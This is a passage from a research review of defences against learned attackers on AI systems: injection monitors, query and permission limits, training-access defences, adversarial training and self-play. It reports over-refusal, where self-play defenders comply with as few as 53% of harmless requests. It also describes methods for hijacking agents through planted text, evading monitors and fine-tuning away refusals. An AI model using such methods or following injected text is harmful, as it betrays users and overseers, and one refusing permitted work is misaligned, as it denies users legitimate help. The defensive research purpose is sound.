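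Making the monitor more sensitive did not solve the problem. In a version with a shorter history, raising the target rate of honest readings sent for review from 5% to 20% reduced the patient attacker's reach only from 86.8% to 77.5%, and increased the estimated cost of reviews from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision. A reference that the attacker can't influence works better in principle. Updating the reference only at inspections, held every 25 cycles, reduced the attacker's reach from 63.8% to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, reach was 65.5%, because an old reference no longer tracks the machine and the monitor has to tolerate larger differences.

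#### Checking the decision

ConfGuard also limits what the agent can do. A fixed policy uses the sensor estimate and its margin of error to choose one of three urgency levels: maintain now, inspect, or take no action. If the agent's work order has a different level, ConfGuard rejects it, allows one retry and then calls a person.

In one example, a planted bulletin tells the agent to replace a part at once, while the sensors indicate 42 to 98 cycles of remaining life. The agent reports the estimate truthfully, so a check on the number would find nothing wrong. ConfGuard blocks the replacement order because the policy calls for an inspection. On one planning model, injected text changed the urgency in 29% of attacks with a protective prompt alone and in none with the decision check.

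This zero follows from the design. Planted text can't alter the sensor readings, so an attacker can obtain only the urgency level the policy would have chosen anyway. The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the work order. Attacks on the part number, technician or schedule succeeded 16% of the time with ConfGuard and 18% without it. Arunkumar and colleagues accept this gap because they price a missed failure at $50,000 and a wrong part at no more than about $2,000.

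The policy also depends on accurate inputs. When the attacker tampered with the sensors, adding the decision check alone raised the attack's success rate from 54% to 88%, because it forced a cautious agent to follow the corrupted estimate. With both checks, the rate was 12%.

An attacker who can't change the decision may try to disrupt the agent instead. Deliberately making the readings look implausible could send 96.1% of decisions to human staff. The agent would then do almost no useful work, although it would do nothing harmful.

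### Limits on the number of attempts

A service can count queries without having any idea what an honest input looks like. The chance that an attacker succeeds within n attempts is

$$P(n)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt i succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, every $p_i$ equals p and the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^n$.

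In an invented example, suppose p is 1% and the service wants to keep the overall risk below 5%. It can allow five attempts. Now suppose the attacker learns from each failure, so its chance of success is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on.

| Attempts allowed | Attacker that repeats itself | Attacker that learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.2% |
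| 10 | 9.6% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 89.6% |

The service could allow the learner only two attempts. A test that measures the success rate of single attempts and assumes that attempts are independent would not reveal this limit.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also overestimate an attacker's success, as it did for Yin and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.6-Terra, because the success probability $p_i$ drops once the easy cases have been solved. Rare rewards can also keep a learner from improving at first. A service therefore needs to measure success at the number of attempts it plans to allow, using an attacker that updates between attempts.

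Published averages give only a rough guide to where the limit should be. Domico and colleagues' Max Loss attack on VGG-16 averaged 255 queries per success on SVHN. At most about a quarter of those successes (255/1,000) can have taken 1,000 queries or more, because otherwise the average would be higher. A limit of 1,000 queries per picture would therefore still allow at least about three quarters of them. A limit of 100 might stop most of them, but the average doesn't show how many took fewer than 100.

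The service also has to decide what to count. A limit per account fails if accounts are cheap, and a limit per picture requires a monitor that recognises altered copies. Limits are more of an obstacle to training. By a rough estimate, Domico and colleagues' policy took 2.5 million training queries, which would require 2,500 accounts for a full day at 1,000 queries per account per day. An attacker might respond by training on a substitute model.

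Prompt injection attempts are harder to limit. One planted web page can reach thousands of agents, each working for a different honest user, so no single account makes an unusual number of attempts.

### Permissions and confirmation

Permissions limit what an attacker gains after taking over an agent. Suppose an injection succeeds 10% of the time against an agent that can transfer up to $5,000. The expected loss is $500 per attempt. If the agent can transfer no more than $50, the expected loss falls to $5, although the injection works just as often. The limit has to apply to the total, because an agent that can make any number of $50 transfers can still lose the full amount, only more slowly.

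OpenAI recommends that users of its Atlas browser run the agent without logging in to their accounts, or log in only to the sites a task requires. A hijacked agent then can't send email unless the user has logged in to an email account. OpenAI also advises against broad requests, such as telling the agent to review all emails and take whatever action is needed, because hidden instructions have more influence over an agent with that much freedom.

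Atlas is designed to ask the user before making purchases, sending emails and taking some other consequential actions. In OpenAI's example of an injected resignation letter, this would let the user read the letter before it was sent. The agent would already have followed the attacker's instructions, so confirmation limits the damage only if the user reads carefully. If users overlook one bad request in five, a 10% rate of hijacking becomes a 2% rate of harm. Rewarding an attacker for completed harm could also teach it to choose actions that look routine, and users may grow careless if an agent asks too often.

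Other systems enforce permissions in ordinary software outside the model, and Arunkumar and colleagues describe three of them. CaMeL derives a plan from the user's request and runs it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. It completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Progent lets a developer write rules for which tools an agent can call, and prevents an attack from loosening those rules unnoticed. IPIGuard plans the sequence of tool calls in advance and rejects any call outside it.

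These systems can make certain harmful actions impossible, but they check only where a value came from and where it may go, not whether it is true. When Arunkumar and colleagues placed a monitor of this type behind their maintenance agent, sensor attacks succeeded 54% of the time, the same rate as before. The monitor did stop all the attacks on part numbers and schedules that ConfGuard had missed, so the two kinds of limit work well together.

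OpenAI says that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". ConfGuard can offer a deterministic guarantee because a maintenance decision has three possible levels of urgency, and there is independent evidence for choosing among them. A browser agent can take far more varied actions, and it rarely has a second source that shows what the user wanted.

### Limits on training access

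An attacker who can train a model can try to remove its safeguards. Developers offer *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts a finished model to a customer's needs, and some services let customers apply reinforcement learning with their own reward. By rewarding harmful answers, a customer can teach the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the developer has published the model's parameters, known as *open weights*, an attacker can do the same on their own hardware.

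In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) found reinforcement learning more damaging than training on written examples of harmful answers. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the prompts in the StrongREJECT safety benchmark, up from 5.8%. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, whereas training on examples often reduced them sharply.

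#### Leaving the learner nothing to compare

Their defence, TokenBuncher, removes the variation that reinforcement learning depends on. If a model gives the same refusal every time, all the rewards in a GRPO group are equal and the model learns nothing. Feng and colleagues express this as a limit on the size of the training gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

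Here θ is the model's parameters, C is a constant, and $\bar H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which measures how unpredictable it is. Because of the square root, cutting the entropy by a factor of 100 lowers the limit by a factor of only 10. The effect on a group of answers can be larger. If a model gives the same refusal 99.9% of the time, all four answers in a group will be that refusal 99.6% of the time, and the group will then provide no signal.

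Directly minimising the entropy on a set of harmful prompts still left the 7-billion-parameter model giving harmful answers 42.5% of the time after an attack, because some unfamiliar prompts continued to produce varied answers. TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning itself, so that training covers a wider range of the model's possible responses. It rewards the model for predictable answers to harmful prompts, and a second reward keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original.

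TokenBuncher also prepares for an attack that gets past this barrier. During some training steps, it teaches the model to put 99% of the probability on the next word of a safe answer and to spread the remaining 1% randomly over all other words. This has little effect in normal use. But an attacker who pushes probability away from the refusal amplifies the random part, and the output tends to become nonsense.

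In tests with three models, four reinforcement-learning methods and two safety benchmarks, models with TokenBuncher gave harmful answers at most 1.9% of the time after an attack. Models with one of four earlier defences, mostly designed to resist training on examples, did so between 26.5% and 85.6% of the time. TokenBuncher reduced ordinary performance only slightly, with the 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics falling from 89.4% to 87.6%.

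The team also tried to defeat its own defence. Training for 500 steps, or rewarding the attacked model for less predictable answers, left harmful answers at or below 2%. Prompts from an unfamiliar source, built around role-play and invented scenarios, raised the rate to about 14%. Adding some of those prompts to the defence's training brought the rate below 1%, but a defender can do this only for prompts it anticipates. The protection may also be weaker against attacks that combine methods, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who trains on examples first can recover a harmful tone, though this weakens the model's abilities.

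#### After the weights are public

A developer who releases a model's weights can no longer control how long anyone trains the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that this undermines most defences built into open models, because their designers prepare for an attack of limited length and an attacker can train for longer.

One study applied six defences to four models and trained each protected model on harmful examples at three speeds. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a 0-to-1 scale. For Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest setting, all six protected models ended within 0.013 of the unprotected model's score. The attacker did not always succeed, since one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability.

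These results don't refute TokenBuncher, because it was not among the six and the attacks used written examples instead of rewards. But they are a reason for caution about its 500-step test, since an attacker with the weights can train for longer or use a different method or different data, and the defender can do nothing more to stop them.

#### Testing the customer's reward

A provider that keeps the weights has more options. The customer supplies the tasks and the rewards, but the provider generates the answers and updates the model. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, use this control to test the reward itself. For about half of the prompts, the provider secretly replaces some of the model's answers with openly harmful ones from another model, by default 6 in a group of 24. It then compares the average rewards:

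$$\delta=\bar r_{\text{planted}}-\bar r_{\text{own}}$$

If δ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of all the rewards in the group. Suppose the customer gives the planted answers an average reward of 8 and the model's own answers an average of 1. Then δ is 7, and training pushes the model away from whichever of its own answers the customer rewarded most. The provider never trains the model on the planted answers.

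In the main test, one prompt in five was harmful and the rest came from a harmless number puzzle. Training without a defence raised the model's average harmfulness score from 6.8 to 28.6. With Bait, the score stayed at 6.8, and the model learned the puzzle as well as it did without a defence. With two other harmless tasks, Bait reduced the scores from about 60 to 14.5 and 22.0, but these results varied widely between runs.

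Early in training, the test often flags honest customers by mistake. It flagged up to 75% of the harmless groups, because a model that can't yet solve a task gets no reward, and neither do the planted answers. These false alarms did little damage, since reversing a set of equal rewards changes nothing.

An attacker who knows about Bait might try to recognise the planted answers and give them low rewards. When Huang and colleagues tested this, the share of harmful groups that escaped detection rose from about 5% to 31%, but the model did not become more harmful. The planted answers resemble the answers the attacker wants the model to learn, so giving them low rewards also penalises the model's own harmful answers. With only one planted answer per group, the protection was weaker and the harmfulness score reached 13.7. The team tested only this kind of informed attacker, on models of up to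 8 billion parameters.

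## Does training the target on learned attacks make it robust?

The limits described so far leave the target as easy to fool as before. *Adversarial training* changes the target itself: the developer finds attacks that work and trains the model to resist them. In its standard form, it places a minimisation around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\ell(\theta;x,a)\Big]$$

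Here θ is the target's parameters, x is an ordinary input, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of allowed attacks, such as all changes within a distortion budget. The loss ℓ is high when the attack succeeds. The inner step finds the attack that maximises the loss on the current target, and the outer step searches for the θ that makes this worst-case loss as small as possible.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use the best attacker they have. Let S(φ, θ) be the success rate of attacker φ against target θ. A developer who trains against attacker $\varphi_0$ gets a new target $\theta_1$ that this attacker rarely beats. But

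$$S(\varphi_0,\theta_1)\;\le\;\max_{\varphi}S(\varphi,\theta_1)$$

and nothing in the training limits the gap between the two sides. The useful test is therefore to train a new attacker after the fix. Even that gives only a lower bound on the target's weakness, because the new attacker may have trained badly.

### An early test on malware

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to alter malicious Windows programs until a detector classed them as harmless. The agent could make up to ten changes to each program, each meant to leave it working. It received only the detector's classification, and a reward of 10 for evasion and 0 otherwise. After training, the agent got 12% of ransomware programs it had not trained on past the detector, compared with 9% for random changes.

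The team then added 1,543 successful evasions to the detector's 100,000 training programs and retrained it. The agent's success rate fell from 12% to 8%, which the paper describes as a 33% drop. With 200 test programs, that is a fall from about 24 evasions to 16, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The agent also never trained against the retrained detector, so the experiment measured only the left-hand side of the inequality above.

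Anderson and colleagues also found that the software they used to alter the malware left unusual marks in the files, so the retrained detector may have learned to recognise those marks instead of the malware. If so, retraining would not protect against an attacker who used different software. Some of the evasions were also useless to an attacker, since two of the ten altered programs that the team checked no longer ran properly.

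### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go allows a cleaner test because wins are easy to count, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained to beat one such program, KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attackers won more than 97% of games against a version that searched far enough ahead to be superhuman, although they lose to human amateurs.

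The main attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until the attacker captures it. Human experts can learn to use the attack, and a novice can learn to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already started some of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. For the second, the team ran nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

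The first defence reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%. Further training against the defended program raised it to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. Win rates depend on how far the program searches before each move, which Go researchers measure in *visits*. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
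|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Uses a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
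| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker learned to beat the program at 512 visits with less than 5% of the program's training compute, but made almost no progress at 4,096 visits. Still, every defended program lost often to at least one new attacker, and most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. Although these variants look similar to a person, training on one did not reliably protect the program from the next.

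The nine rounds showed no sign of the cycling described earlier. With a modest amount of search, each new version of the program usually beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every round. However, it remained vulnerable to new attacks.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that a program trained on enough attacks might become fully robust. Finding those attacks is the main difficulty, since training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. They also suggest defences that update during an attack, as some of the adaptive monitors do.

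*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result in the video game StarCraft II. A defence called PATROL worked when one attacker faced one victim and the defender knew what to expect, but it failed when the number of hostile agents changed and the attackers retrained.

### OpenAI's loop of discovery and retraining

OpenAI uses adversarial training on a commercial product, the agent in its Atlas browser. When its trained attacker finds a new kind of successful injection, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against it, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. Engineers also study the recorded attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the agent's safety instructions. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same process. In December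 2025, all Atlas users received an agent retrained this way.

OpenAI claims that the loop can make attacks harder and more expensive, and so reduce the real risk over time. But it compares prompt injection to online scams and says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. The announcement gave no success rates from before or after the retraining.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a successor to the Atlas attacker. The new attacker was built from GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's production models. OpenAI then included the attacker's injections in GPT-5.6's training.

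In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. The attacks that people had written for the competition no longer worked at all. OpenAI also reserved the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, and some whole categories of task, for testing only. GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, although faulty test cases may have lowered its scores a little.

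GPT-Red could send drafts to GPT-5.6 and revise them, so this was a much harder test than replaying old attacks. But its training had ended with GPT-5.5, so the 4% figure doesn't show what an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 could do.

Outside researchers have come closer to answering that. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded on about 18% of single attempts. On a different benchmark, an attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded 36% of the time. The tasks differ from OpenAI's, and these two models may not have had exactly the same training as the one OpenAI tested, so retraining the attacker may explain only part of the gap. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat 4% as the model's general failure rate. Wallace and colleagues also write that robustness "remains far from solved".

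### Three defences tested with new attackers

In 2026, three research teams trained attackers against their own defences. All three defences learn from prepared attacks rather than attacks produced by a reinforcement-learning policy, so the experiments test whether training on prepared attacks also protects a model from learned ones.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train a model to have the same internal state whether or not a prompt contains an attack. The training minimises

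$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_0(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

where h[ℓ, t] is the model's activations at layer ℓ and token t, and $h_0$ comes from the original model. The sum covers only the last few tokens, typically about six, which are the same in both prompts and mark the point where the model begins its response. The model's long written reasoning comes later, so the method needs no examples of it.

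Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, use an agent's own mistakes to train it. They plant instructions in records of completed tasks and sample what the agent would do next. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the ones the agent proposed, including any in which it obeyed the planted text. They train the agent on the explanation and the correct action.

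In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) change how a model reads untrusted text. A language model has many *attention heads*, each of which assigns weights to earlier tokens and draws more information from those with higher weights. The defence adds to each head a learned gate that multiplies the weights of tokens from untrusted sources by a number between 0 and 1. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal weights, a gate of 0.1 on the untrusted token reduces its share of their combined weight from 50% to 0.1/1.1 ≈ 9%. The surrounding software labels the sources, so the model doesn't have to guess which text to trust.

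The last two teams used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking language model with GRPO. To make rewards less sparse, it also rewards the attacker for beating an easier model. Shah and colleagues built their own GRPO attackers. In the table, "SecAlign version" means the same model protected by SecAlign, a rival defence.

| Defence | Target | Attacker trained on | Attempts per case | ASR without defence | ASR with defence |
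|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency (injections) | Qwen3-8B | Defended model | 8 | 96% | 59% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | Defended model | 8 | 100% | 37% |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | Defended model | 8 | 100% | 96% |
| Activation consistency (jailbreaks) | Qwen3-8B | Defended model | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | Defended model | 40 | 94% | 1% |
| | Gemma-4-E4B | Defended model | 40 | 88% | 33% |
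| Self-reflection | Llama-3.1-8B | Defended model | 1 | 98.5% | 17.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Defended model | 1 | 59.5% | 17.0% |
| Attention gates | GPT-OSS-20B | Defended model | 1 | 95% | 3% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | SecAlign version | 1 | 97% | 10% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | Defended model | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign version | 1 | 99% | 1% |

If the attacker was trained on the defended model, the figure without the defence comes from a separate attacker trained on the undefended model. In the rows for transferred attackers, both figures come from the same attacker.

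The rows use different numbers of attempts, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. A 17% success rate on one attempt could become anything from 17% to 77% within eight attempts, depending on whether the same cases fail every time. Self-reflection might therefore be no stronger than activation consistency against a persistent attacker.

#### Prepared attacks can favour the wrong defence

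Shah and colleagues compared activation consistency with a simpler method that trains the model to reproduce its normal answer when a prompt contains an attack. On GPT-OSS-20B, the simpler method let fewer prepared injections through on all three benchmarks. But attackers trained against each defence broke the simpler method in 57% of cases and activation consistency in 37%, so a developer who tested only prepared injections would have chosen the defence that was weaker against trained attackers.

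In the self-reflection experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on the same attacked tasks and correct actions but left out the explanations. A new attacker succeeded against it 60.0% of the time, compared with 59.5% against the undefended model. The success rate was 65.0% against a version trained with explanations that identified the injection but did not discuss the agent's own mistakes. Training on attacks and correct actions therefore gave the model no measurable protection against a new attacker. The comparison of good and bad actions seems to have provided all the benefit, although the team tested this on only one model.

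#### A strong defence can starve its attacker

Shilov and colleagues found that their defence, attention gates, was more vulnerable to an attacker trained against SecAlign than to one trained against the gates themselves. The attacker trained on the SecAlign version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded against the gates 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the attacker trained on the gates. The researchers think the gate-trained attacker had too few rewards to learn from. It succeeded on only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the SecAlign-trained attacker.

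This affects how much weight to give the other very low figures in the table. The jailbreak attackers used against activation consistency trained on 15 forbidden requests and made only about 1,800 attempts, while the injection attackers made about 19,000. The success rates of 0% and 1% may partly reflect how little the attackers learned. Neither the activation consistency team nor Wang, Li and colleagues reported results for an attacker trained against a weaker defence and then transferred.

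The attacker's training settings can matter too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 attackers that used the same method with different settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest against another. One attacker with standard settings is therefore a weak test of a defence, even if it trains on the defended model.

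Shilov and colleagues also attacked their own defence with white-box access to the model's parameters, using an automated search to tailor the attack to the gates. The attack still reached a 50% success rate, but needed about three times as much computing power as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. Against black-box attackers, the attention gates have the best results of the three defences.

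### Training attacker and defender together

OpenAI's loop alternates between finding attacks and fixing the weaknesses they exploit. In *self-play*, the attacker and the defender learn during the same training run. In each round of GPT-Red's training, the system picks a task and a defending model, and gives the attacker a goal and one place to insert text. The attacker tests drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. The system then updates both models.

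The main argument for self-play is that the attacks adapt as the defender improves. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the third kind were the most robust on tests they had not trained on. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that a defender trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks.

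Self-play doesn't guarantee robustness, however. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused its blind spot. A program that only plays a copy of itself may never reach the positions that would reveal a mistake both copies make.

#### Cycling and loss of variety

GPT-Red's self-play showed little sign of cycling either. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker had not lost its old methods.

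Loss of variety is a more common problem. Suppose an attacker starts out using two tricks equally often, and one succeeds 20% of the time and the other 10%. If each update sets the use of each trick in proportion to its number of successes, the ratio of the better trick's use to the other's doubles every time. After five updates, the attacker uses the better trick 32 times as often, and the defender has almost no chance to learn about the weaker one.

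*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found the same pattern in real training. In all 72 updates examined, the successful attacks were less varied than valid attacks as a whole. The attacker's range still narrowed when both sides trained together, but more slowly than when the defender was frozen. This fits the example, because a frozen defender never learns to block the favourite trick.

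*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tested two ways of adding randomness to the attacker's choice of words. One made the attacks slightly more varied in wording and meaning, but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. The other changed almost nothing. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that neither method had restored a real variety of strategies. They suggest rewarding the attacker directly for using different strategies.

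Another remedy is to train the attacker against more opponents. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When it trained against nine frozen defenders with different weaknesses, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weakness. *CoER* (2026) trains each side against both current and past opponents, and starts the attacker with a varied set of successful examples so it doesn't have to learn from sparse rewards alone.

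Training against a pool of opponents protects a model mainly against attackers that resemble those in the pool. *PoolFlip* (2025) tested this in a simulated contest for control of a computer. A defender trained against a pool of strategies did best against new attackers whose timing was related to the timing it had seen in training. No practical pool can contain every strategy, so a model trained this way still needs testing against a new attacker.

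### What honest users lose

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks has an incentive to refuse too much, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained through self-play without private reasoning complied with only 53% of harmless requests. A Qwen model trained in the same way complied with 95%, so over-refusal varied greatly between models. Letting the models reason privately before they answered reduced it. *CoDeL* (2026) includes attack-free tasks in the defender's training, and GPT-Red's defenders earn their reward partly by finishing the user's task.

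The three defences in the table also had drawbacks. Activation consistency lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83% to 75%, although most other models lost only two to six points. The simpler method it was compared with cut Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on one set of ordinary tasks from 70% to 7%. New attackers succeeded against that model in 43% of cases instead of 50%, but this improvement was worth very little given the lost accuracy.

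The attention gates hardly affected question-answering, but they reduced the share of tasks Llama-3.3-70B completed in one demanding agent benchmark from 34% to 18%. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked to summarise emails and flag any injections, the gates also reduced the share it flagged from 11% to 3%. A model that silently ignores an attack protects the user for the moment but doesn't warn anyone about it.

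Self-reflection raised Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on AgentDojo from 28% to 37%, perhaps because the training data also taught the model to use tools better. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 61% to 52%.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and ten of them contain an attack. If the Qwen results carried over, self-reflection would prevent about four hijackings a day and cause about 900 more ordinary tasks to fail. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two benchmarks and uses an invented attack rate. An operator might accept that many failures for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that only summarises web pages.
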